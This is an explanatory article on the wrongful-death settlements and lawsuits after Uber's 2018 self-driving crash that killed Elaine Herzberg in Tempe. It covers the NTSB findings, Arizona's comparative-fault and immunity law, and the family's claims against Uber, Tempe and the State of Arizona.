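# The civil settlements and lawsuits after the 2018 Uber self-driving death in Tempe

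## The crash, the relatives and Arizona's law on wrongful death

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian recorded as killed in a collision with a self-driving car. Her husband and daughter settled with Uber within ten days, without filing a lawsuit. Her parents and her son hired their own lawyers, and a year after the death the husband and daughter sued the City of Tempe and the State of Arizona. The value of these civil claims depended on what happened in the last few seconds before the impact and on how Arizona law divides blame for a death.

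### The crash

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates crashes, published two reports on the Tempe crash. *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010* came out in May 2018. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* followed in November 2019 with more exact figures.

Herzberg was crossing in the middle of a block. The nearest crosswalk was to the north, about 360 feet away according to the preliminary report and 380 feet according to the final one, and the median had signs directing pedestrians to use it. Her blood tested positive for methamphetamine, at a level the NTSB considered a strong sign of impairment, and for an inactive by-product of marijuana.

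The car was travelling at about 44 mph in a 45 mph zone. Its sensors first detected Elaine Herzberg about six seconds before impact (5.6 in the final report). The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It did not register an imminent collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

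Even then the car did not brake hard. Volvo's own automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber's software could brake in an emergency, but only after a one-second pause, added out of concern about false alarms, and only if braking within a set limit would still prevent the collision. It would not brake hard merely to reduce the force of the impact. In 2018 the NTSB had relayed Uber's blunter statement that emergency braking was "not enabled" under computer control. The car therefore depended on its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee whose job was to watch the road from the driver's seat and take over when needed. A television show was streaming on her account for the whole trip. She looked down about six seconds before impact, looked up with about one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

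### What the NTSB found on cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber had contributed through poor procedures for assessing risk, poor supervision of its operators, and inadequate measures against "automation complacency", the tendency of people who supervise a reliable machine to stop paying attention. It attributed these failings to an inadequate safety culture at Uber's self-driving division. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and the Arizona Department of Transportation's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing". It did not list the City of Tempe as a contributor.

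Behind these conclusions lie findings that a lawyer could turn into arguments about fault:

- **The operator.** An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start a response that prevented the crash.
- **Uber.** About five months before the crash the company went from two operators per car to one, and it rarely checked the video from inside its cars. Volvo simulated the crash with its own emergency braking switched on, in 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. That was Volvo testing Volvo's product and assuming ideal sensors, but a British test with a crash dummy pointed the same way.
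- **The state.** Arizona required no application and no safety plan from a company that tested with a person in the car.
- **Herzberg.** Arizona law required her to yield to traffic when crossing mid-block, though it also required drivers to take due care to avoid any pedestrian on the road. The NTSB thought drugs "possibly" explained her decision to cross. It could not tell whether she missed the car, misjudged its speed or assumed it would brake.

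The NTSB's findings would not bind a jury. The agency does not assign legal fault, and federal law bars any part of its crash report from being used as evidence in a suit for damages over the same crash. The NTSB concluded that weak state oversight contributed to Herzberg's death, but relatives who wanted to prove this in court would have needed their own evidence.

### Who may sue, and for what

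A wrongful death action is a civil suit in which close relatives seek damages for their own losses from a death caused by someone else's fault. Sections 12-611 to 12-613 of Arizona's statutes govern these suits.

Under Arizona's wrongful death statute, reproduced in Justia's *12-611. Liability* (2023), a person or company is liable for a death if the deceased could have sued over the same conduct had she lived. If Herzberg would have had a good claim against Uber had she survived with injuries, her relatives have one for her death. Any rule that would have defeated her claim against the city also defeats theirs. *29.3 The Statutes*, a chapter of an Arizona legal handbook, likewise states that the wrongful death law neither widens nor narrows what counts as a legal wrong.

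The Arizona Legislature's *12-612. Parties plaintiff; recovery; distribution; disqualification* limits who may sue to the surviving husband or wife, a child, a parent or guardian, and the personal representative, who administers the dead person's estate. The representative sues on behalf of the relatives. The spouse, children and parents are the statutory beneficiaries, meaning the law entitles them to damages. Another chapter of the handbook, *29.6 Who May Not Be a Plaintiff or Beneficiary*, explains that brothers, sisters, grandparents and former spouses get nothing, however close they were to the person who died.

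All the relatives who pursued claims over Herzberg's death were on the list. They went to lawyers in two groups:

- her husband, Rolf Ziemann, and her daughter, Christine Wood
- her mother, her father and her son

According to *29.4 Plaintiffs and Beneficiaries*, also from the handbook, the people who may bring the action have no order of priority, so a widower does not come before a mother.

The relatives do have to share one action, though. Whoever files it sues "for and on behalf of" the other beneficiaries as well, and each receives money in proportion to his or her own damages. One benefit is that a defendant does not face five trials over one death, with five juries free to disagree about who was to blame. It disadvantages families who are not acting together, because a relative with a separate lawyer and separate aims still has a stake in a case that somebody else may be running.

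Under FindLaw's *§ 12-613. Measure of damages; nonliability for debts of decedent*, the jury awards what it "deems fair and just" for the injury that the death caused the survivors. Flow Lawyers' *Wrongful Death Laws in Arizona* lists financial loss and the loss of love, companionship and guidance, and JacksonWhite Law's *Arizona Wrongful Death Statutes* adds the survivors' own pain and suffering. The jury may also consider "mitigating or aggravating circumstances", so the award can depend on a company's conduct as well as on the family's grief. The dead person's creditors have no claim on the money when the action is for the relatives.

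Arizona law sets no formula for wrongful death damages and no cap on them. Article 2, section 31 of the state constitution forbids the legislature to pass any law limiting the damages for causing a person's death or injury. A company facing a wrongful death claim therefore cannot look up the most it might have to pay, which is a reason to settle early if the facts are against it.

Arizona generally allows two years from the death to file a wrongful death action, according to Flow Lawyers, though claims against public bodies have their own deadlines. The relatives therefore had until March 2020 to sue Uber, four months after the NTSB finished its investigation.

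### Dividing the blame

Herzberg's own conduct would have come up in any trial. Arizona uses comparative fault, under which a jury divides the blame by percentage and each defendant pays only its own share. In some other legal systems, a pedestrian who carelessly steps into traffic loses the whole claim.

Under the Arizona Legislature's *12-2505. Comparative negligence; definition*, a claimant's carelessness reduces the damages in proportion but does not bar the claim, unless the claimant caused the harm intentionally, wilfully or wantonly. The claimant's fault includes any fault that the law attributes to the claimant, so Herzberg's share of the blame reduces what her relatives receive. The jury decides this fault "in all cases", so a judge could not have dismissed the claim simply because Herzberg was crossing mid-block with methamphetamine in her blood.

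The Arizona Legislature's *12-2506. Joint and several liability abolished; exception; apportionment of degrees of fault* largely ended joint and several liability in 1988. Under that older rule, a plaintiff could collect the full damages from any one of several wrongdoers, who were left to divide the cost among themselves. A defendant now owes only its own percentage of the damages. When the jury sets the percentages, it must consider everyone who contributed to the death, including people and companies outside the lawsuit. It can assign a share to such a "nonparty at fault" if the plaintiff has settled with that nonparty, or if a defendant gives notice before trial that the nonparty was to blame.

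There are a few exceptions, including one under which a party is responsible for the fault of its agent or servant. Uber would have had to pay for its operator's share as well as its own, so the two can be treated as one.

An invented example shows how much turns on who is in the courtroom. Suppose a jury puts the family's damages at $10 million. It gives Uber and its operator 70% of the blame, Herzberg 20% and the City of Tempe 10%. (These numbers are for arithmetic only. No jury ever set percentages for Uber or for Herzberg.)

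| | Share of blame | If Uber is a defendant | If Uber has settled and is a nonparty at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber and its operator | 70% | Uber pays $7 million | Uber pays nothing under the verdict |
| Herzberg | 20% | $2 million comes off the damages | $2 million comes off the damages |
| City of Tempe | 10% | The city pays $1 million | The city pays $1 million |
| The family collects under the verdict | | $8 million | $1 million |

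The family loses the $2 million for Herzberg's share either way. If Uber is a nonparty at fault, the family also can't collect Uber's $7 million from the verdict, and all it gets from Uber is the settlement. If the settlement paid $3 million, for example, the family ends up with $4 million in total, half of what it would have won with Uber in the case. Under the old rule, it could have collected the missing part from the city, which would have owed $5 million in all.

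The opposite can also happen. If Uber had paid $9 million to settle, the city would still owe its $1 million, because its share does not depend on what anyone else has paid. For this reason, according to HPY Law's *How Settlement Credits Work* (2019), Arizona defendants generally don't need a "settlement credit", a deduction for money the plaintiff has already received from someone else. A family that settles first is in effect betting that the settlement is at least as large as the share of damages a jury would later assign to the company.

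Plaintiffs do lose money this way. In *State Farm v. Premier Manufactured Systems*, a case about a leak from a defective canister, the parties agreed that one company was 75% at fault and the other 25%. The company with the larger share had gone out of business with no insurance, so State Farm, which was suing to recover its customer's damages, argued that the other company should owe the full amount. The court of appeals disagreed, and the Arizona Supreme Court upheld that result in 2007, which meant State Farm could recover only a quarter of the damages.

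*Tort "Reform" in Arizona* (1993), a note in the *Arizona Law Review*, objected that injured people now had to bear the entire loss when a wrongdoer could not pay, and that the legislature had made no exception for injuries that cannot be divided. A death is such an injury, because it cannot be split into a part that Uber caused and a part that the city caused. The defence of the rule is that without it, a city 10% to blame could end up paying most of the damages for a technology company's mistakes. Uber, unlike the canister maker, was not bankrupt, and the relatives who settled with it chose a certain sum over an uncertain one.

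The example simplifies by assuming that every claim is for negligence. Under the Arizona Legislature's *12-2509. Scope of contribution and comparative negligence*, a victim's carelessness is no defence to a strict liability claim, which people can bring over a defective product without proving that its maker was careless. If the family had won a strict liability claim that Uber's driving system was a defective product, Herzberg's 20% might not have reduced the damages Uber owed.

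The rule also gives the remaining defendant a reason to blame whoever has settled. In the example, the city saves $100,000 for every percentage point of fault it shifts from itself to Uber. Uber, having settled, has little reason to contest this, because a finding against a nonparty creates no liability and can't be used as evidence in another case. The family would then have to defend Uber's conduct.

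## The relatives' claims against Uber

### The husband and daughter

Uber stopped its self-driving tests in every city right after the crash. Eight days later, on 26 March 2018, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended the company's tests in the state. Ducey had courted self-driving companies with light regulation, but he wrote to Uber's chief executive that he expected these companies to put public safety first and that the crash was "an unquestionable failure" to do so, as Korosec reported in *Uber's Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona's Governor* (2018).

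Two days after that, the husband and daughter had settled with Uber. Neuman reports in *Uber Reaches Settlement With Family Of Arizona Woman Killed By Driverless Car* that their lawyer, Cristina Perez Hesano, confirmed the settlement on the night of Wednesday 28 March. Over the next day she told reporters, in much the same words each time, that "the matter has been resolved." She did not name her clients and said they would not comment further.

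Reuters called this a settlement in a story that ran in Insurance Journal as *Uber Settles with Family of Victim of Driverless Accident* (2018), but Perez Hesano disputed the term. When Phoenix New Times, a local paper, asked her whether "resolved" meant that the two sides had settled, she repeated her sentence by email. After the paper published *Uber 'Resolves' Matter With Family of Arizona Woman Killed by Self-Driving Car*, she said it "would be incorrect to state" that a settlement had occurred, and the editors corrected the headline. It is hard to see how a claim over a death could be resolved in ten days without a settlement. A strict promise of confidentiality would explain her care with the word, but that is a guess.

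Uber declined to comment. Neither side has disclosed the sum, the terms or whether Uber admitted anything. The husband and daughter presumably signed a release, a promise not to pursue Uber further over the same event, because companies normally require one in return for a settlement payment.

The Associated Press reported on 29 March, in *Lawyer for Victim's Family Says Matter With Uber 'Resolved'*, that nothing indicated Herzberg's relatives had sued Uber, though some later accounts say the company "settled a lawsuit". So Uber never had to answer formal allegations from the husband and daughter or go through discovery with them, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath.

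### What each side knew in March 2018

When the husband and daughter settled, official statements about fault still favoured Uber. The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, said the company was likely not at fault, as Jenkins reported in *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault for Its Self-Driving Car* (2018). She told the San Francisco Chronicle that the collision would have been hard to avoid whether a computer or a human was driving, because Herzberg came out of the shadows into the road. Her department had barely begun investigating. Moir later told Phoenix New Times she regretted that her remarks had become a distraction.

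On 21 March the police released a 22-second video that helped both sides. The view of the road seemed to support Moir, since it shows a dark street and then Herzberg suddenly appearing in the headlights. The view of the cabin shows the operator looking down until just before the impact. The press was also investigating Uber's testing. Vanian's *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident* (2018) cited a New York Times article that said Uber's operators had to take control more often than those at rival companies. Reuters had reported that Uber's newer cars carried fewer lidar sensors, which use lasers to detect objects.

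Much more damaging evidence came out after the settlement. On 24 May, the NTSB disclosed in its preliminary report how early the car had detected Herzberg and that Uber had not enabled emergency braking. On 21 June, the Tempe police released a report that called the crash "entirely avoidable" and faulted the operator. The NTSB did not publish its findings on Uber's safety culture until November 2019.

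Neither side has described the negotiations, so the effect of this timing on them can only be inferred. Uber almost certainly knew more than the relatives. It had designed the software, so it knew how the car was set up to brake, and it knew it had cut the operators in each car from two to one. The husband and daughter had the video, which was already decent evidence that the operator was careless, but they probably could not show that the software had detected Herzberg in time for an attentive driver to avoid her. If so, Uber had good reason to settle before the NTSB published anything, and the relatives gave up leverage by not waiting another two months.

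The family also had reasons to settle early. Uber was under unusual pressure in late March, with its testing halted and the governor publicly blaming it. It may have been willing to pay more to end the dispute quickly, and that pressure could fade. Some later findings were also favorable to Uber. The NTSB's May report also disclosed Herzberg's positive drug test, and in March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The NTSB had said its investigation would take 12 to 14 months, so the family would have had to wait at least a year for the full findings. An early deal also spared them a public argument over how much Herzberg was to blame.

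Because the settlement sum is not public, outsiders cannot tell which side the deal favored. Three more relatives could still sue, so Vanian was premature in writing that Uber had avoided future civil litigation over the crash and a possible court precedent on liability.

### The mother, father and son

On Friday 30 March, a Phoenix lawyer, Patrick McGroder, said that Herzberg's mother, father and son had hired him and that the other relatives' settlement did not affect their case (Schwartz, *More Relatives of Victim of Uber Driverless Car Crash Hire Lawyer*, 2018). He and two partners were in the "initial stages of investigation" and had that week sent Uber a letter of representation, which tells a company that someone has a lawyer but does not start a lawsuit. Uber again declined to comment.

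In March 2019, the Arizona Republic reported that the three relatives' claim had not been settled, and Uber still would not comment. No later settlement, lawsuit or judgment on their claim against Uber is publicly known. The general two-year deadline for suing passed in March 2020. The relatives seem most likely to have settled confidentially before then, because the NTSB's final report had made the facts look much worse for Uber, but they may have dropped the claim.

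Two other Arizona cases give a rough idea of what claims like theirs can be worth:

- **A mother.** In the Ninth Circuit's *Villaman v. Schee* (1994), a truck driver who had fallen asleep killed a 33-year-old farm worker. A jury put his mother's loss at $350,000, apart from punitive damages, even though he also left a widow and children. He had lived with his mother and supported her.
- **Adult children.** In the Arizona Court of Appeals' *Brady, et al. v. Tempe Life/Brady/McKee/Hospice* (2022), an 82-year-old man died after a fall at a nursing facility. A jury put the losses of two of his children at $830,000 and $700,000.

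Herzberg's parents and son would each have had to prove what they had personally lost, and Uber's lawyers would have asked how close they had been to her.

*Brady* also illustrates the risk of settling first. The two children settled with the nursing facility shortly before trial, and the jury then assigned it 75% of the blame. The jury assigned 20% to the remaining defendant, a hospice, so the child whose loss was $830,000 could collect only $166,000 from the hospice, on top of whatever the facility had paid her.

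### Could the first settlement bind the others?

McGroder was very probably right that it could not. The worry arises because the relatives share a single wrongful death action, so a careless or hostile relative who files it could, in principle, sign away everyone's rights.

The Arizona Supreme Court blocked that in 2002, in *Wilmot v. Wilmot*. A widow had sued over her husband's death. He had six adult children from an earlier marriage, long estranged from him, who were slow to respond when her lawyer wrote to them about the case. On the day the widow settled, her lawyer received a letter from another lawyer saying that the children were about to hire him. The widow's side went ahead anyway, and the trial judge confirmed the settlement and dismissed the case, which ended the children's claims too.

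The Supreme Court threw out those orders. It held that someone who sues for the whole family has a fiduciary duty to protect the other relatives' interests as well as her own. She cannot settle their claims without their express consent, even if she has told them about the case. The court also objected that nobody had told the children the amount, and it rejected the defence law firm's policy of secrecy as an excuse.

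The same protection applies when nobody has filed a lawsuit, as in the Uber case. In the Arizona Supreme Court's *In Re Estate of Milliman* (1966), a woman claimed to be a dead man's widow and settled a claim over his fatal car crash for $50,000. He had never divorced his first wife, who was living in New York with their six children. According to the later *Wilmot* decision, the woman knew this when she settled. The insurer argued that it had committed no fraud and that the court order approving the settlement should stand, but it lost. In *Wilmot*, the court took from this case the rule that a relative may settle before suing but needs the other survivors' consent to settle for them.

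A relative can still settle only his or her own claim. *Wilmot* allowed for a defendant who is "willing to make separate settlement agreements with individual claimants", and *Brady* applied the idea twenty years later. Three siblings of the two children who had settled complained that nobody had asked for their consent. The court said their consent was unnecessary because the settlement covered only the two children's claims. *29.14 Settlements*, a chapter of the Arizona legal handbook, says that all potential beneficiaries must consent to a wrongful death settlement. After *Brady*, that is too broad for a settlement limited to one person's share.

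The terms of the Uber deal are secret, but the mother, father and son probably kept their claims. News reports described a deal with the husband and daughter alone, which would not have settled the other three's claims. Even if the agreement was written to cover the whole family, it should not have bound those three without their consent, and McGroder's statement suggests that they had not given it.

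*Wilmot* requires a jury to work out each relative's loss separately and add up the results. Uber could therefore owe the parents and son the full value of their own losses, reduced for Herzberg's share of the blame, regardless of how much it had already paid the other two relatives.

Uber's best remaining argument would have been the single-action rule. In *Villaman*, the farm worker's widow sued the driver and his trucking company for herself and her children, and settled for $180,000. His parents filed a separate suit but did not deliver it to the defendants until the court had entered judgment in the widow's case. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court covering Arizona, ruled that his mother could not sue the driver and the company again.

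That argument looks weak for Uber. The husband and daughter never sued Uber, so there was no earlier action or judgment to block a second suit. The Ninth Circuit also stressed that the driver and company in its case had not known about the mother until her daughter-in-law's suit was over. It noted that courts elsewhere had made exceptions when defendants knew about other relatives and left them out. Uber had a letter from McGroder within days of the first settlement, and possibly before it.

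In *Villaman*, the widow had not sued the trucking company's owner, who had pushed the exhausted driver to keep going. Two of the three judges let the mother's case against him stand because relatives do not have to sue everyone responsible for a death in the same action. The chief judge dissented, arguing that Arizona allows only one action per death. Under the majority's reasoning, settling with Uber did not by itself prevent Herzberg's husband and daughter from suing somebody else.

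## The lawsuit against Tempe and Arizona

In September 2018, Herzberg's husband and daughter demanded $10 million from the City of Tempe and $10 million from the State of Arizona, half for the husband and half for the daughter. On 18 March 2019, the anniversary of her death, they sued the city and the state for wrongful death, according to KTAR's *Family of woman hit, killed by self-driving Uber sues Tempe, state*.

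Herzberg's daughter, Christine Wood, and her husband, Rolf Ziemann, had already received money from Uber. The company never disclosed how much, but Wood later put the settlement in the low millions in an interview for Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022). She and Ziemann, who was Herzberg's widower, bought a house in Mesa with it. Herzberg's mother, Sharon Daly, told the magazine that some months after the first deal, Uber had also settled with her, Herzberg's father and Herzberg's son, whose claim still looked open in 2019.

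The demands on the city and the state were ambitious. Under comparative fault, which limits each defendant's liability to its share of the blame, a city 10% to blame would owe $10 million only if the jury valued the family's losses at $100 million.

### The deadlines

A notice of claim is the written demand that Arizona law requires before anyone sues a public body. Under the Arizona Legislature's *12-821.01. Authorization of claim against public entity, public school or public employee*, it must explain the basis of the claim, name a specific sum that would settle it and give facts to support that sum. The Arizona Supreme Court said in *Deer Valley Unified School District No. 97 v. Houser* that the rule is meant to let the public body investigate the claim, settle it before a lawsuit and budget for the cost.

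The claimant has 180 days to file the notice, and missing the deadline bars even a strong claim. A separate statute, the Arizona Legislature's *§ 12-821 — General limitation; public employee*, allows one year to sue. Public bodies don't have to answer a notice, but if they don't respond within 60 days, the law treats the claim as denied and the claimant can go to court. Tempe never responded to its notice, according to the Associated Press' *Family of Woman Killed by Autonomous Uber Sues City*.

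The lawsuit met the one-year limit, even counting from the night of the crash. The notice to the state may have missed its 180-day deadline, which fell on Friday 14 September 2018. Phoenix New Times obtained the notice under the public records law, and its article *$10M Claim Blames Ducey, State for Uber Self-Driving Crash That Killed Woman* gives the filing date as 18 September, 184 days after Herzberg died. The article is the only source for that date, which could be the day an official logged the notice rather than the day it arrived.

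Even if the date is right, the notice may still have been on time. Under the statute, the filing period starts when the claimant realises there has been harm and knows, or ought to know, the "cause, source, act, event, instrumentality or condition" that helped to cause it, which can be later than the day of the death. A notice filed on 18 September was on time if the period started on 22 March or later.

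The relatives could have argued that they knew within hours that a car had killed Herzberg, but had no reason yet to suspect that careless state oversight had helped cause her death. The state could reasonably have answered that the statute's list is joined by "or", so knowing the event (the crash) and the instrumentality (the car) may be enough to start the time limit. It could also have argued that its role was publicly known, because experts were criticizing Arizona's lax rules in the press the day after the crash, according to Wired.

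The Tempe notice also dates from September 2018, though the exact day is not public. KTAR placed it in February 2019, when the press found out about it. If it was also late, the relatives would have had a harder time explaining the delay, because they blamed a brick path that anyone could see, and Wood had often crossed the road there herself.

The statute requires judges to resolve factual disputes about the notice as early as possible before trial. No ruling on whether the notice was late in this case is publicly known, and the state may never have raised the issue.

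### The case against Tempe

Tempe had laid X-shaped brick paths across the median. Herzberg used them just before she stepped into the northbound lanes, where the car hit her. Her husband and daughter argued that the city had created a danger by building a path across a median where it did not want people to cross. They said a "do not cross" sign at the spot showed that Tempe knew people were using the path.

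Arizona's governments must keep the roads they control reasonably safe for travel. The Arizona Court of Appeals applied this rule in *Moore v. City of Cottonwood* (2026), a nonprecedential decision. A 16-year-old had drowned after her car got stuck in a flooded wash, and her father sued the city and the county because no signs warned drivers of the risk. Each government said the other was responsible for the road. The court released the county from the suit because the city had annexed the road, painted its lanes and put up the signs at the wash. The principles it applied came from cases decided well before 2018, so they would also have applied to Mill Avenue. Tempe had paved the median and would have struggled to deny controlling it.

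The relatives still had to prove that the path was unreasonably dangerous and that it contributed to Herzberg's death. The city could make a good case against this by pointing to the nearby crosswalk and to four signs in the median that warned people not to cross. The path was reportedly meant to let cars cross the median when one of the nearby bridges closed, and was never intended for pedestrians.

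The last point explains why the bricks were there, but it is weaker than it sounds because a pedestrian at night sees a paved route across a planted median and cannot know that it is for diverted traffic.

Wood's account to Wired would have helped both sides. She said that she and her mother had often crossed at that spot, sometimes to charge their phones at an electrical outlet in the median. This suggests that people crossed there regularly and that the city should have noticed. It also suggests that Herzberg knew the place and its signs well. A jury could have decided that she went to the median for the outlet or out of habit, and might have done so even without a path.

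### The design defence

Tempe could also have relied on A.R.S. 12-820.03, a statute that protects public bodies from claims over road design. According to Osborn Maledon's *Glazer v. State of Arizona* (2015), a law firm's summary of the leading case, the public body must prove that the injury arose from a plan or design for the road and that the design met generally accepted engineering standards at the time. If the road has an unreasonably dangerous hazard, the public body must also prove that it gave a warning good enough to let people protect themselves.

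In *Glazer*, a driver on Interstate 10 swerved to avoid a truck in 2007, crossed an 84-foot dirt median and hit Diana Glazer's car head-on. Glazer was badly hurt, and her husband and daughter died. She sued the state for not building a barrier, and the jury put 100% of the blame on the state and awarded $7.8 million. The highway dated from 1967, when the standards did not call for a barrier. The Arizona Supreme Court held that the state could use the defence even though traffic had changed a great deal since then. The state still lost, because it had put up no warnings and a reasonable jury could find the median unreasonably dangerous.

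Tempe had a stronger defense than the state had in *Glazer*, because it had posted signs. The relatives would have answered that a sign telling people not to cross is a poor warning when it stands next to a paved path across the median. I-10 had no such contradiction, so *Glazer* does not settle whether Tempe's signs were adequate. Tempe would also have needed an engineer to testify that the path met the standards of its day, and no public evidence shows whether it did.

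*Glazer* should also have worried Tempe because the jury blamed only the state, even though a truck had forced a driver to swerve and she had lost control of her car. The city could not be sure that a jury would assign it a small share of the blame just because Uber's failings were much more conspicuous.

### The missing bricks

After the crash, Tempe replaced the brick path with trees, ground cover and decomposed granite, and added more no-crossing signs. The Associated Press reported that the city replaced the path at about the time the relatives filed their notice.

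A jury could not have treated this as an admission that the path was dangerous, though it looks like one. Rule 407 of Arizona's rules of evidence bars plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove that the defendant was careless or that its earlier warnings were inadequate. Without the rule, a city would have a reason to leave a hazard in place until the lawsuit was over.

Plaintiffs can use a repair to prove other things, if the defendant disputes them. For example, removing the path showed that Tempe controlled the median and could take out the bricks. If the city had told the jury that it needed the path because of bridge closures, the relatives could have answered that the city was now doing without it.

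### The case against Arizona

The notice to the state made a much broader accusation, that a "rush to be first in the 'tech boom' era" had made Arizona's roads unreasonably dangerous. It named Governor Doug Ducey and John Halikowski, the director of the state's transportation department.

The fullest study of the state's role is by DeArman, in *The Wild, Wild West*, an article in the *Arizona Law Review*. The rules that applied to Uber came from an executive order that Ducey signed in August 2015, and there were only four of them:

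- The person operating the car had to be an employee or contractor of the company, or someone else it had authorised.
- An operator had to monitor the car and be able to take over.
- The operator needed a driver's licence.
- The owner had to prove that it could pay for accidents.

Another order followed on 1 March 2018, less than three weeks before the crash. DeArman objects that neither order explained who would be liable after an accident or how the state would protect other people on the road.

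In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars after the company refused to apply for a permit, and Governor Ducey publicly invited Uber to Arizona. Kratter and Morrison point out in *Defendant’s Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause* that Arizona's transportation department promoted the state as a place where companies needed "no special permits or licensing". They were defending Uber's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, against a criminal charge and had a strong reason to spread the blame, but the NTSB largely agreed with them on this point.

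The political case against Ducey was strong, but the legal case was much harder to make. The governor's office seems to have known this before the crash, when Ducey's chief of staff, Kirk Adams, told Phoenix New Times that the state would probably not be liable if a self-driving car killed someone.

### Immunity for policy decisions

Under A.R.S. 12-820.01, Arizona's public bodies have absolute immunity for decisions that determine "fundamental governmental policy", even bad or careless ones. Marder's law review note on *Kohl v. City of Phoenix* explains how the Arizona Supreme Court has distinguished these decisions from the everyday work of carrying them out.

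*Kohl* was about a 13-year-old boy whom a car killed in 1996 as he cycled through a Phoenix intersection with no traffic signal. The city used a computer program to rank 150 to 200 candidate intersections by factors such as traffic and past collisions. Its engineers studied the top 20 and recommended eight to ten of them for signals. The intersection where the boy died had never ranked higher than 71st, so no engineer had looked at it closely. His parents sued and lost. The court held in 2007 that using the program was a policy decision and that the lack of a signal "flowed directly" from it. (Phoenix put in a signal after the boy's death, which did not help his parents' case either.)

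In 1998, the court in *Fidelity Security Life v. State* reached the opposite result, holding that the state was not immune. The plaintiffs had suffered losses when an insurance company failed, and they said the state had let the insurer keep its licence despite knowing it was insolvent. A statute already set out how much money an insurer needed. The court reasoned that whoever wrote those rules had probably made policy, but that "those who apply the rules and regulations day to day do not".

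Three years later the court made the same distinction in *Doe v. State*, a case about a state-certified teacher who molested a child. Deciding which convictions disqualify a teacher is policy, but the state has only qualified immunity for how it processes an individual teacher's application. Under qualified immunity, the state is liable only if its employees were grossly negligent or meant to cause harm.

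The relatives' lawyers evidently had this line in mind. Their lawsuit dropped Ducey and Halikowski and named only the city and the state. The complaint, which DeArman quotes, described Arizona's decision to let Uber and others experiment on its roads, then said: "This lawsuit does not challenge those decisions." It challenged the "careless and imprudent manner" in which transportation officials had carried them out. The claim about the executive order also seems to have changed. According to Phoenix New Times, the notice alleged that Ducey had created the order negligently, whereas the complaint alleged that the order was "negligently implemented".

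The new wording was sensible but probably not enough. In *Fidelity* and *Doe*, the state had detailed rules and the plaintiffs could point to an official who had misapplied them. Arizona had hardly any rules for self-driving cars that an official could misapply. In substance, the complaint was that the state should have demanded more of Uber, and *Fidelity* lists "the direction and focus of an entire regulatory scheme" among the decisions that are immune. The state could also cite *Kohl* and argue that the lack of inspections resulted directly from Ducey's policy of light regulation.

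The relatives' best argument rested on the second of Ducey's four rules, which required an operator to monitor the car. Vasquez was not the first operator who failed to do so. Wired reported that Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018, and fired nine of them. If a state official had asked whether Uber's operators were watching the road, the state might have learned this before Herzberg died. The state's failure to ask looks more like careless enforcement of a rule than a policy choice.

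The state would have replied that it had chosen not to spend staff time on inspections, and the statute expressly protects decisions about how to use personnel. Even if a judge had rejected that defense, the relatives might have had to prove gross negligence, as in *Doe*. In the quoted parts of their complaint, they accuse the state only of ordinary negligence.

Another problem was that the notice relied on the state's duty to keep roads reasonably safe. That duty falls on whoever controls the road, which at the crash site was apparently Tempe. The Arizona Court of Appeals noted in *Moore* that police patrols don't amount to control of a road, and letting a company test cars on one seems no closer to control.

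Under the immunity rule, a state is much safer in court if it writes almost no safety rules, because detailed rules give its officials something to get wrong and so expose it to lawsuits like *Fidelity*. DeArman wants Arizona's legislature to create a body that can supervise self-driving companies and punish them. She also cites the journalist Edward Niedermeyer's warning that governments which forgo regulation "invite personal injury lawsuits", though Arizona would probably win such lawsuits.

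### How the case ended

The state was still fighting the lawsuit when the NTSB published its final report in November 2019. Shortly afterwards, the state argued that Uber was partly to blame because the company was "vicariously liable", or legally answerable, for its operator. Any blame that a jury assigned to Uber would have reduced what the state might owe.

Wired reported in 2022 that "the case was dismissed" but gave no date or reason. A web search found no other account of the outcome. Wired's sentence directly follows a description of the state's defence, so it is unclear whether the claim against Tempe was also dismissed.

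A judge may have dismissed the case after ruling that the state was immune or that the notices were late, or the relatives may have given up. They may also have settled, since plaintiffs normally ask the court to dismiss a case once the other side has agreed to pay. A quick defeat over the notices seems unlikely, because the state was still arguing about blame at least eight months after the relatives sued. The court file would show why the case was dismissed, and Tempe's council minutes might show whether the city paid anything.

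## What a trial of Uber would have decided

Herzberg's husband and daughter could have claimed that Uber's operator was careless, that the company itself was careless, that its driving system was a defective product, and that its conduct was bad enough to justify punitive damages. The claim about the operator was the easiest to win, and a jury could have decided it without evaluating the software.

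### The operator's carelessness

The rule that would have made Uber pay for its operator's fault is *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". *Self-Driving Car Accident Case in Arizona is Making Legal Waves*, a post by the lawyer directory Enjuris, applies it to the crash. The family would have had to prove that the operator, Vasquez, was doing her job at the time, that she was careless, and that an attentive operator would have saved Herzberg.

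Uber would have struggled to contest the first point, because Vasquez was on shift, in Uber's car, on a route Uber had assigned. Using a phone broke company rules, but an employee who does the job badly is usually still acting within the scope of employment.

The evidence of carelessness was also strong. The NTSB found that Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, including 23 glances in roughly the last three minutes before the crash. On her first loop that night, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of Mill Avenue.

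Vasquez's defence lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, later argued that she was only listening to *The Voice*, a talent show, on her personal phone, not watching it. They said the phone near her knee was a second one, on which Uber required her to follow work messages. Vasquez had told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no activity at that point. This dispute could matter a great deal in a criminal case, but it hardly affects Uber's civil liability. Uber answers for a careless employee if she was watching television, and was at least partly careless itself if she was reading messages because it told her to.

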